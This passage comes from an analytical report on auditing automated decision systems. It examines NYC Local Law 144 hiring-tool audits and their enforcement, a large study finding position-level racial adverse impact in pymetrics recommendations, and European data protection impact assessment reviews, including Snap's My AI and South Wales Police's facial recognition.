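Combining several years of data gives an auditor a larger sample, which helps because a single year at one employer often contains too few people for a reliable comparison. But old results then dilute new ones. In the example above, the reference group's rate is 50% and the other group's falls from 45% to 39%, so the current ratio is 0.39/0.50 = 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold. If the auditor pools both years and each contributes half the applicants, the other group's rate is 42% and the published ratio is 0.84, above the threshold.

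The table shows the same employer over a longer period, assuming the number of applicants is the same each year and the other group's rate stays at 39%.

| Year | Other group's selection rate | Ratio from that year's data | Ratio from the latest two years | Ratio from all years so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
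| 4 | 39% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 39% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.797 |

With a two-year pool, the low ratio appears one year late. If the auditor keeps adding to the same pool, the ratio first drops below 0.8 in year seven. By then, applicants from that group have been worse off for about five years, during which every published ratio was 0.8 or higher.

Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool. The DCWP lets an employer rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time, and the employers don't need to be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose one employer supplies a tenth of the records, and its rate for the group falls to 39% while the others stay at 45%. The pooled rate is then 44.4%, and the ratio falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit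 on its website.

Pooling can still be useful. An auditor could publish the pooled ratio next to the latest year's ratio to give readers both a steadier figure and a more current one.

### Employers who publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and examined the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, a problem the study calls "null compliance". Even an employer with a covered tool may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit where a student didn't find it, or notified applicants by email instead of on its website.

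Whether a tool is exempt depends partly on how much weight people in the company give its score, so two employers can use the same model and only one needs an audit. Groves and colleagues trace this to lobbying by vendors and employers for a narrower definition. During the consultation, civil society groups warned that the words "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt.

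Fear of lawsuits may also lead some employers to keep a completed audit private, or to avoid an audit altogether, which *Null Compliance* calls deliberate ignorance. No federal body has promised to protect employers who disclose a low ratio to comply with a city law, and the fine for not publishing may be much smaller than the cost of losing a discrimination case.

The employers who publish audits are not a random sample, which makes change hard to track. If employers with worsening impact ratios tend to stop publishing, the average published ratio can rise even when hiring becomes less fair.

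### What auditors could get from vendors

Employers are legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor that built the tool usually holds the data. Groves and colleagues found that auditors had to persuade vendors to release it, and vendors often cited trade secrets or the sensitivity of the records. Two auditors blamed non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers. Another described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said auditors had to be fairly aggressive to get what they needed.

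Access to records affects comparisons between years as well as the quality of each audit. If a vendor supplies all its records one year and a selection the next, the impact ratio can change for that reason alone. Groves and colleagues warn that this freedom to choose records makes changes in impact ratios an unreliable measure of whether the law is working. While drafting the rules, the city also replaced the average with the median as the basis for scoring rates, which one auditor said caused delays and extra work.

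Auditors' independence was also in doubt. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had another department of the same company do their early audits, which the DCWP's rules don't allow. Others hired firms they already had a relationship with. Several auditors also sold advice on data management or reducing bias, and some earned more from that than from audits. Two auditors pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

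Closer relationships between auditors and clients have some advantages, though. One auditor said that working with clients on their data made the later audit better. An auditor who also advises the client can help find the cause of a ratio of 0.7, whereas a strictly independent one can only report it. For a harm that emerges after deployment, that help may be more useful than another ratio, but advising the client also gives the auditor a commercial reason not to upset them.

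### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit which concluded that the DCWP had enforced the law ineffectively from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt give one of the fullest accounts of the audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would profit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper, which advises employers, describes the main findings in the same way.

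The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. If real callers fared no better, only about one in four complaints that people tried to make by phone reached the department. Complaints were extremely rare, and the DCWP had not investigated why.

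The Comptroller's staff then repeated one of the DCWP's own checks, a review of 32 companies that had published audits. The DCWP had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for several. Both reviews covered only companies that researchers had already identified as publishing something, so neither could show how many employers should have published an audit but hadn't.

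DLA Piper reports that the DCWP did not use its formal review workbook or consult the city's technology office when judging possible violations, though it could have done both. Timko and Schmidt add that the department did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits or when the last one took place. An employer could therefore let its audit lapse with little risk that the city would notice, which is a serious weakness in a law distinguished mainly by its yearly deadline.

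*Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints and says the law gives the DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The DCWP's reply fits the Comptroller's reading better, because the department said it relied on complaints for lack of resources. The department also denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this defence is weak because it had found one problem where other reviewers found 17.

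The DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadline, consult technical experts, and interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

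The department has since changed. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. According to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 report in the newspaper The Chief, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

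That makes a real test of Local Law 144 more likely than at any time since 2023, although hiring audits will have to compete for attention with personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Even perfect enforcement by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) would ensure only that the audits exist and meet the rules. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's official page on the law, invites people to report a missing audit, summary or notice, but does not include a low impact ratio among the grounds for a complaint. The department refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

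### Does publication deter?

Supporters of the law can answer that its main effect comes before employers publish any audit. An employer that has to publish its ratios may first fix a biased tool or decide not to use it. If so, the small number of audits and the few visible repairs would be signs of success.

There is some evidence that the law changed employers' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools even though the city wasn't enforcing it. Several auditors also told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to adopt broader policies on the responsible use of AI. One said the resulting documents gave ordinary staff a basis for having a say in how their company used AI. These auditors sell advice on such policies, so they have an interest in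 believing it works, but they also saw their clients' reactions firsthand.

Published audits can't confirm that publicity deters bias, because concealment would produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 employers have covered tools, and 30 of those employers have tools with a ratio below 0.8. If publicity deters bias, those 30 fix their tools and all 100 publish good results. If it deters only disclosure, the 30 publish nothing and the other 70 publish good results. Every published result is good in both cases. The number of reports differs, but nobody knows how many employers have covered tools, so the count can't show whether any reports are missing.

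The results don't fully fit either explanation, since about half of the audits contain a low ratio. Some employers evidently don't think such a figure will hurt them. They may be right, because a reader has to find the page, understand the ratio and know that 0.8 matters. Some auditors and vendors also add reassuring conclusions. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that showed every result in green although the audit used only test data. Another auditor awarded passes even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

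An employer's decision to avoid the tools isn't necessarily good for applicants either. The employer may go back to having people read résumés, and *Null Compliance* notes that no law requires employers to disclose how biased those people are. Whether applicants benefit depends on how the tool compares with the recruiters, which the audits weren't designed to measure.

If the deterrence theory is right and employers repair tools because they expect to publish the results, ratios should improve between the first audit and the second, particularly where the first ratio was low. Researchers could check this, but with only 13 pairs of audits, some apparently based on the same data twice, it is too early to say whether ratios improve.

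### Evidence that would decide the matter

Gerchick and colleagues have released their dataset, so anyone could compare the 2023 ratios of the 13 reports that had a successor with those of the 12 that didn't. If the 12 without a successor had much lower ratios, employers were probably withdrawing bad results or bad tools, and the published series would not reliably show how hiring had changed. With 25 reports, only a large difference would be convincing.

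Better evidence would require more complete records. Like Groves and colleagues, Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository, and they want it to keep old audits. They also want each audit to give the tool's version, the date of its first use and the period that the data cover. Employers would explain who reviewed the results and how the company decides what to change in response. These explanations would help to show whether a low ratio leads employers to fix the tool, information that is missing from the current summaries.

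With those records, a researcher could separate tools the vendor had substantially changed from tools it had left alone. If ratios move noticeably after big changes and stay fairly stable otherwise, yearly audits can show change. But if the ratios of unchanged tools move by 0.1 from one year to the next, a fall of 0.05 after an update is very weak evidence that the update had an effect.

The researcher would still need to know how much of the yearly change in ratios comes from the auditors. To find out, the city could give two independent auditors full access to the same tool's records for the same year. Each would choose the data and the comparator, as auditors do now. If they got nearly the same ratios, the case for requiring an audit every year would be much stronger. If their ratios differed by as much as published ratios change in a year, the city would learn more from one careful study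 of each widely used tool than from another round of audits.

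## Can an average hide the harm? Four million job applications

An audit that combines different jobs can report a high impact ratio even if the ratio for one of those jobs is very low. The best evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games and now belongs to the hiring-software firm Harver. Outsiders have examined its pre-launch tests, a recent New York audit and four years of its real recommendations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found no adverse impact when all the recommendations were combined, but about one in ten of the positions that could be tested separately had adverse impact against Black applicants.

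### How two jobs cancel out

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own announcement, uses a hypothetical example to explain the problem. A vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and each job attracts 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
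|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 (60%) | 500 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 350 (35%) | 500 (50%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs combined | 950 (47.5%) | 1,000 (50%) | 0.95 |

The 100 extra Black applicants selected for warehouse work offset most of the 150 missing from finance, but that doesn't help someone who wanted the finance job.

The combined ratio also depends on where people apply. If 1,500 of the 2,000 Black applicants choose the warehouse and 500 choose finance, the vendor selects 53.75% of them, compared with 50% of White applicants. If 500 choose the warehouse and 1,500 choose finance, it selects 41.25% and the ratio drops to 0.825. A recruiting campaign for warehouse staff could therefore improve the published ratio without any change to the finance model.

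Combining jobs can cause false alarms too. If Black applicants mostly apply for a job that selects few people of any race, their combined selection rate will be low even though each job selects every group at the same rate.

### What pymetrics tested before launch

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics builds a model for a particular role:

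1. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's best performers in that role play the games, which measure traits such as attitude to risk.
2. The company trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a sample of past players.
3. It runs the model on a separate test group, usually more than 10,000 past players who have stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group.
4. It checks whether any group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, at two different cut-offs. If so, it retrains the model or abandons it.

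In the summer of 2020, Wilson and colleagues examined the source code for this process. They tried to get a biased model past the check by supplying deliberately skewed training data, but failed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. The company paid for the work through a grant to their university, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees, but Wilson and colleagues state that the company did not alter the audit's methods or results.

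The test group had an important weakness: it consisted of people who had played the games for a variety of earlier jobs, and applicants for a new job might be quite different. Wilson and colleagues could not check this directly. They took some reassurance from the company's statement that it retested each model yearly on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but their audit did not cover those retests. Frida Polli of pymetrics also told TechTarget that the company continually tests its algorithms once they are in use.

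In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues quote the company's written steps for testing adverse impact, which call for a separate test of each combination of position and location. So pymetrics had adopted job-by-job testing, at least on paper, years before outside researchers used the same approach to find adverse impact in the company's recommendations.

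### Four years of recommendations

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not block publication.

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was too large to be a likely result of chance. For the second condition they used a z-test:

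z = (s′ − s) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here s is the group's selection rate and n is its number of applicants, s′ and n′ are the same figures for the most selected group, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. A gap counts if z is at least 1.96. In the finance example, z is about 6.8.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when positions were tested separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data to test for Black applicants (10.62%) had adverse impact against them. Black applicants sent those 82 positions 39,986 applications, 25.87% of all they submitted, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (The researchers' announcement rounds the 25.87% to 26% and mislabels it as a share of applicants.) If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the most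 selected group's rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced.

For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.32%) had adverse impact, and 14.74% of their applications went to those positions.

Sorting the positions by occupation still hides most of the problem, as the results for Black applicants show.

| Occupation | Impact ratio for the occupation | Positions with adverse impact |
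|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 5 of 34 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 16 of 115 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 8 of 48 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 2 of 8 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 2 of 64 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 3 of 41 |

Only architecture and engineering has a ratio below 0.8, and that figure comes from just eight positions. An auditor who reported results by occupation would have passed computing and mathematics, where one position in six had adverse impact.

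### What the New York audit reports

pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises an audit from July 2025, which used data from 2024. Harver ran the tests, and the audit firm BABL AI checked them. Black applicants had the highest selection rate, 59.0%, and the lowest impact ratio for any racial group large enough to include was 0.914, for Asian applicants. The company's introduction tells readers that "our assessments are fair", while BABL AI's report states that the audit did not certify the model as free of bias.

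The summary gives one set of rates for all positions together. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge data this way, so the auditor may have been following the guidance. Race was also unknown for 317,513 of the 474,711 applicants, or 67%.

The audit and the study can both be right, because the study's data end in 2022. Between the two periods, Black applicants went from the lowest selection rate of the four largest racial groups to the highest. pymetrics may have improved its models, its clients may have changed, or more Black applicants may have applied for jobs whose models favoured them, as in the warehouse example. Without results for each position, a reader can't tell whether finance applicants fared better in 2024 than in 2022.

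Employers may still find such a summary persuasive. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the vendor's published audits had led her to expect an example of best practice. She thinks buyers tend to take an audit's findings at face value.

### Did the harm emerge after launch?

If every model passed its test before launch, the adverse impact in those 82 positions appeared only when real people applied. This could have happened in several ways.

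The applicants may have differed from the test group from the start. Employers may also have used models for positions they weren't built for, since 555 models covered 1,746 positions, or about three positions per model. Or the gap may have opened gradually as different people began to apply. Some models may never have passed the standard test, because pymetrics customised its testing for some clients.

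Bommasani and colleagues combined each position's applications over the whole period and did not report the pre-launch test results, so their paper doesn't show which of these explanations applies. A mismatch from the first day seems most likely for many positions, because pymetrics did not choose its test group to match each job's applicants. The records included the date of each application, so comparing early and late applicants could have helped to answer this. But the researchers' access ended on 31 December 2025, and their agreement required them to delete the data within 24 hours.

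If the gap existed from the start, one check after the first few hundred applicants would probably reveal it, and waiting a year for a review would only prolong the harm. Repeated checks are needed to catch a gap that opens later.

The study also doesn't show that the company's yearly retests failed. If a model had adverse impact in 2019, and pymetrics discovered this and replaced the model in 2020, the position could still be among the 82, because the earlier applications remain in the data. Neither the study nor the New York summary gives the number of models pymetrics withdrew after a retest, so the retests could have caught many of these harms or none.

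### Chance findings and other objections

Harver did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The company's earlier defence was an analysis by pymetrics researchers, who found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny but reported only averages.

Anybody who tests 772 positions will find some large gaps by luck. Before allowing for this, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 positions (17.6%). They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which left 82 positions and aims to keep the expected share of false findings among them to 5%, or about four.

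The correction works only if each individual test is sound, and these may not be, because comparing a group with whichever group happened to have the highest rate exaggerates the significance of the gap. But the same method found adverse impact against White applicants in only 4 of 877 positions (17 before the correction), so this exaggeration is unlikely to explain most of the results for Black applicants.

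Raghavan and Kim (2026) object in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that the rule flags some practices that don't deserve scrutiny and misses others that do. If an employer selects three of ten Black applicants and four of ten White ones, a difference of one person puts the ratio at 0.75, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The z-test largely removes false alarms of this kind. But if an employer selects 41% of 10,000 Black applicants and 50% of 10,000 White ones, the ratio is 0.82 and the position passes, even though the gap is 900 people and almost certainly not due to chance. Because it misses such cases, the study probably undercounts the positions that deserve a closer look.

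Missing data are a bigger weakness. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect this to make their figures too low, partly because it left many positions with too few applicants of known race to test. But people who state their race may differ from those who don't. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and 54% gave none, so the study applies an American legal standard to many people who applied elsewhere.

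Even in the United States, adverse impact is grounds for investigation, not proof of illegal discrimination. An employer can defend a test by showing that it serves a genuine business need. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and they didn't know whom the employers hired.

### Applicants whom every model rejects

pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so one poor session can affect several applications. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation at all. As a rough comparison, if each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four.

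A simulation makes it less likely that these people were simply weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Applicants who chose among the models that people like them had applied to would still need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

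An audit of impact ratios can't detect this harm, even if it covers each position separately. Each employer sees only its own rejection of an applicant, which looks ordinary, and the people rejected everywhere don't necessarily share a race or sex. Finding the pattern requires records that link a person's applications across employers, which the vendor has but an individual employer doesn't.

### What a reassessment would have to report

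Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position. To show whether a harm is new, a reassessment would also need to report the model's pre-launch test result, along with the dates and version details that most New York audits omit. It would need to state how many positions were too small to test, because readers might otherwise assume those positions had passed.

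Small numbers of applicants would seriously limit tests of individual positions. In the study, applicants who identified themselves as Black submitted about 155,000 applications, or roughly 89 per position over a period of up to four years. Suppose a position attracts 50 Black and 200 White applicants in a year, and its model tends to select 35% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White ones. An auditor using the z-test would detect the gap slightly less than half the time, even though the true ratio of the selection rates is 0.70. Combining several years of data for the same position would help, but it would dilute any recent change. Combining positions that use the same model could also help, but gaps in opposite directions could then cancel out, which separate tests are meant to avoid.

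An auditor could instead add up the shortfalls of the affected positions, so that a surplus in one job doesn't hide a deficit in another. In the two-job example, the combined rates give a shortfall of 50 Black applicants, but the finance job alone has a shortfall of 150. The auditor should count only gaps that pass the statistical test, because random gaps in hundreds of small positions would also add up to a large number.

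pymetrics' written procedure already calls for the calculations for each position, so publishing them would take little extra work. The greater obstacle is probably legal risk, since a list of positions with low ratios would tell rejected applicants which employers to sue. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their own results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for independent researchers.

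## Does review on a change of risk work? Data protection assessments in Europe

Unlike New York City's yearly audits, reviews under European data protection law depend mainly on organisations noticing that the risk has changed. The few cases with a detailed public record suggest that relying on this alone works poorly. Snap updated the assessment of its chatbot three times without correcting a serious mistake, and South Wales Police looked for bias in facial recognition using figures that could not reveal it. The Dutch government did much better by repeatedly testing software from Microsoft and Google, but few organisations have its bargaining power.

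### How an organisation is supposed to know

A DPIA is compulsory when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), which national regulators agreed before the GDPR took effect, list nine criteria for judging whether a high risk is likely. They include scoring people, making automated decisions with significant effects, and handling data about vulnerable groups. Meeting two of the nine is usually enough, so most résumé screeners and benefits models would need a DPIA. If the risk is still high after the organisation has planned its safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data.

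Article 35(11) requires a review if the risk changes once the system is running. An organisation will know about some changes because it makes them itself, for example by using the data for a new purpose. Other changes are harder to notice. Suppose a lender estimated at launch that its model would wrongly refuse 3% of applicants, and the true figure has since risen to 8% because different people now apply. The law now requires a review, but the lender will still have 3% on file until somebody measures the rate again, which is a large part of what a review would involve.

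The duty to review an assessment when the risk changes is circular unless something other than the review reveals the change. The Article 29 Working Party dealt with this by telling organisations they must "continuously assess the risks" of their processing. That makes the rule coherent, but it also means Article 35(11) works best for organisations that already monitor their systems well. An organisation that doesn't may never learn that a review is due, and could sincerely believe it is obeying the law.

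### The three-year deadline that disappeared

A fixed review date would not depend on someone first noticing that the risk had changed, and the regulators' first draft, from April 2017, contained one. WilmerHale's summary of the draft, *Data Protection Impact Assessments under GDPR*, reports a recommendation to reassess after three years, or perhaps sooner. OneTrust's *Article 29 working party (WP29) guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessments* describes the same passage and adds that the right interval would depend on the type of processing and how much it and its surroundings had changed.

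The final version of October 2017 has no three-year interval. It recommends, as good practice, that a DPIA be "continuously reviewed and regularly re-assessed". OneTrust, which sells privacy compliance software, compared the two versions and said that a requirement had been removed. That overstates the change, because both summaries of the draft present the three years as advice, and the final guidelines still tell organisations to review high-risk processing "periodically", without giving an interval.

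A review every three years would have been slow to catch new harms, which would have continued for about 18 months on average before the next review. But it would have given organisations that had noticed no change a set date to check for one. Canada's scheduled updates serve much the same purpose.

The EDPB's draft standard form of March 2026 keeps the European approach of review on a change of risk. An organisation reassessing an existing system can tick a box to show that the processing has changed, or that its organisational or societal context has. The form has no box for a scheduled review. It has fields for the launch, completion and approval dates, but none for the date of the next review.

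Two other parts of the form could help reveal drift. Organisations have to state quality measures or thresholds for each kind of data, and plan how they will monitor and update new safeguards once the system is running. An organisation could use these fields to commit to checking error rates every month, but it could also fill them with a general sentence about keeping data accurate. The EDPB intends national regulators to adopt the finished form or make their own forms compatible with it, so adding a field for the next review date would reach organisations across the EU with very little effort.

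### What organisations say they do

Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, surveyed people who had taken part in DPIAs. They recruited respondents by email and social media in March 2025 and received 29 usable responses. About 38% of respondents were data protection officers, and 62% worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The researchers asked when each respondent's organisation reviews a DPIA and allowed more than one answer.

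| When the organisation reviews a DPIA | Respondents |
|---|---|
| At a fixed interval of a year or less | 16 (55%) |
| At a fixed interval of more than a year | 5 (17%) |
| When the process changes | 17 (59%) |
| When the information system changes | 15 (52%) |
| After a security breach | 7 (24%) |
| Never | 2 (7%) |

If nobody chose both of the first two answers, 21 of the 29 organisations review at fixed intervals, even though the GDPR doesn't specify an interval. They may have found scheduled reviews easier to manage than having to notice changes in risk.

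Hansen and colleagues point out that, on a strict reading, the 41% who did not report reviewing after a change to the process would be breaking the law. This may be too harsh, because some changes to a process don't affect the risk, and an organisation that reviews every year would presumably consider a change at its next review. But a yearly review could come eleven months after a change that should have prompted one immediately.

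Apart from the passage of time, every specific trigger listed in the survey was either a change to the process or system or a security breach. Respondents could write in other answers, but the list did not include complaints, worsening accuracy or a change in the people affected, which are the signs most likely to alert an organisation to an emergent harm when its software has not changed.

With only 29 respondents, the figures are very rough. Even if the sample had been random, the 55% who review at least yearly would be compatible with a true share from about 38% to 72%. It wasn't random, and Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that people reached through privacy networks are probably more engaged than average. Respondents also described their organisation's practice without supplying dated documents, and the survey did not cover whether any review had found a harm.

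Other survey answers suggest why a review might miss a new harm. The most common difficulties were the complexity of the processing (79%) and lack of time (59%). About two-thirds of respondents identified risks from an internal list, which won't include harms nobody has foreseen. Only 17% had a representative of the affected people on the team, and 14% had one from an outside company that processed the data. Most requested information from such companies, but a company that only answers questions may not mention that its model has changed.

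Only two of the 29 respondents (7%) said their organisation published its DPIAs, while 41% said theirs shared them with outsiders on request. The Article 29 Working Party encouraged publication but accepted that a summary, or even just a statement that a DPIA exists, could be enough. Outsiders can therefore rarely compare two versions of a DPIA. The best opportunities to do so have come from regulators, courts and one unusually open government.

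### Five versions of Snap's assessment

My AI is a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, built on a language model from OpenAI. Snap began considering such a feature in January 2023 and launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February. *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), describes five versions of Snap's DPIA for the chatbot. UK law has kept Article 35 in almost the same form since Brexit.

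| Version | What was happening | What Snap wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Launch for subscribers three days later | High remaining risk to users aged 13–17, marked as accepted |
| 13 April 2023 | Release to all UK users six days later | Same entry; still no extra safeguards for teenagers |
| 19 May 2023 | The ICO formally demanded all versions on the same day | Same entry |
| 26 May 2023 | Snap sent this version to the ICO on the same day | Same entry; new description of the notice shown to users |
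| 22 November 2023 | Nearly seven weeks after the ICO's preliminary enforcement notice | Entry corrected; far more detail on data, risks and safeguards |

Snap produced four versions of the DPIA in 13 weeks. The first two came just before launches. The next two came after the ICO had started asking questions, though the decision doesn't give Snap's reasons for writing them. When the ICO first asked for the DPIA informally, Snap declined to share it because it was a "live document" that the company was still updating.

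All four nevertheless contained the same entry about teenagers, which recorded a high remaining risk. Under Article 36, a company must consult the regulator before it begins processing data if the remaining risk is high, and Snap hadn't. Snap said its staff had judged the risk to be medium but recorded it wrongly. A senior executive said that "this mistake was then iterated, without anyone in the team noticing". The ICO accepted this and found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult.

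The explanation clears Snap of that breach, but it is also evidence that a company can update a document without reassessing the risk. Teenagers were the most obvious vulnerable group, and they made up about 35% of My AI's daily users in the UK between 1 March and 18 April. Snap's staff updated the document three times without noticing that it said the risk to teenagers was still high. Either they didn't reread that part or they didn't think about what it meant.

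Snap also had newer evidence that its assessments did not reflect. From April to June 2023, it kept a daily log of problems with My AI's responses. The ICO cited this log as a source on the sensitive data passing through the chatbot, including data about users' ethnicity and sexual orientation. The ICO provisionally found that none of the first four versions of the assessment described this data clearly. The log began too late to help with the first version, but by May Snap was probably collecting information that its reviewers should have used.

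At about the same time, Snap weakened a safeguard by moving a warning to a support page, where fewer people were likely to see it. The warning, which told users not to share confidential or sensitive information, had previously appeared when they first opened My AI. The fourth version described the move but gave no reason for it. Snap had moved the warning itself, so it did not need sophisticated monitoring to know that the risk might have changed.

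The ICO's preliminary notice of 6 October threatened to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate DPIA. The first four versions had given mostly one-word risk scores without explaining them. The fifth was much better. In it, Snap set out step by step which data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, its advertising supplier, and how long it kept each kind. It also assessed seven general risks, explained each score, described the alternative safeguards it had rejected, and considered teenagers separately.

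Snap then made some practical changes, introducing a revised notice in December 2023 and letting parents turn off My AI on a teenager's account by February 2024. Other safeguards in the fifth version were older. For example, Snap had already told the ICO in July 2023 that it passed OpenAI information on whether a user was aged 13 to 17. Part of the improvement was therefore only in the documents.

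The fifth version doesn't count as a catch under the four-step test, because the regulator had raised the problems first. The ICO found that the assessment met the legal standard as of 22 November 2023, but it did not decide that My AI was safe, and it expressly avoided endorsing Snap's conclusions. Snap had concluded, for example, that people would, if anything, be more cautious about what they told My AI than about what they typed into an ordinary search service. Snap could have tested this against a sample of real conversations, and would have learned more from that than from further reasoning about how users would probably behave.

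### What 290 alerts could not show

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a local resident, challenged this in court after the police used it near him in December 2017 and March 2018. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal found fault with both the force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and its attention to possible bias, but under separate laws.

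The DPIA failed because the police assumed in it that they were respecting the right to private life. The court held that they were not, since officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. As a result, the police had not properly assessed the risks or planned how to address them. The judges rejected some other criticisms because the police had explained how the system worked and had acknowledged that people might find it intrusive. The false assumption was present from the start, and repeating the assessment would have exposed it only if somebody had questioned whether the police were acting lawfully.

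The part of the case about bias is more useful for judging reviews. Under the Equality Act 2010, a public body has a continuing duty to consider whether its policies might discriminate. The force completed an initial equality assessment in April 2017 and never did another. In a less formal review, an officer later checked the 290 alerts the system generated from mid-2017 to June 2018 and reported seeing no bias by sex or ethnicity.

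| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

It is hard to tell whether the higher figure for women is a warning sign. A number of the women's false alerts came from two people on the watchlist, whose faces were so generic that the software often matched them to strangers. The share of false alerts also depends on how many wanted men and women happened to walk past.

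To find out whether the software was more likely to flag an innocent woman than an innocent man, the officer needed to know how many women and men it had scanned. Suppose it scanned 100,000 people. If half were women, it falsely flagged 0.17% of the women and 0.25% of the men. If a quarter were women, it falsely flagged 0.34% of the women and 0.17% of the men. If about 40% were women, the two rates were the same. The same 290 alerts are therefore compatible with bias against women, bias against men, or no difference between them.

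The police couldn't supply the missing totals because the system immediately deleted the data of almost everyone it didn't match. The force could have kept this privacy protection and still tested the software on volunteers, or had observers estimate the make-up of the crowd. The Court of Appeal held that the possibility of built-in bias "needs to be tested" and that the police had never tried to satisfy themselves about it, either directly or through an independent check.

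The manufacturer, citing commercial confidentiality, would not release details of the faces on which it had trained the software. The court thought the refusal might be understandable but that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty to a supplier. The manufacturer typically released a new version of its algorithm every year. A force that installed an update would have good reason to repeat any test for bias, even if its officers used the cameras in the same way as before.

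*Bridges* shows how a reviewer can look at real data after deployment and be reassured by figures that don't establish whether the software is biased. Nobody proved that it was, so the case is not an example of a review missing a known harm. Police lawyers relied on the human check, since two people had to agree before anyone acted on an alert. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers. They also rejected the argument that a trial of the software deserves more leeway, because that is when a public body most needs to gather information about bias.

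### The Dutch tests of Microsoft and Google

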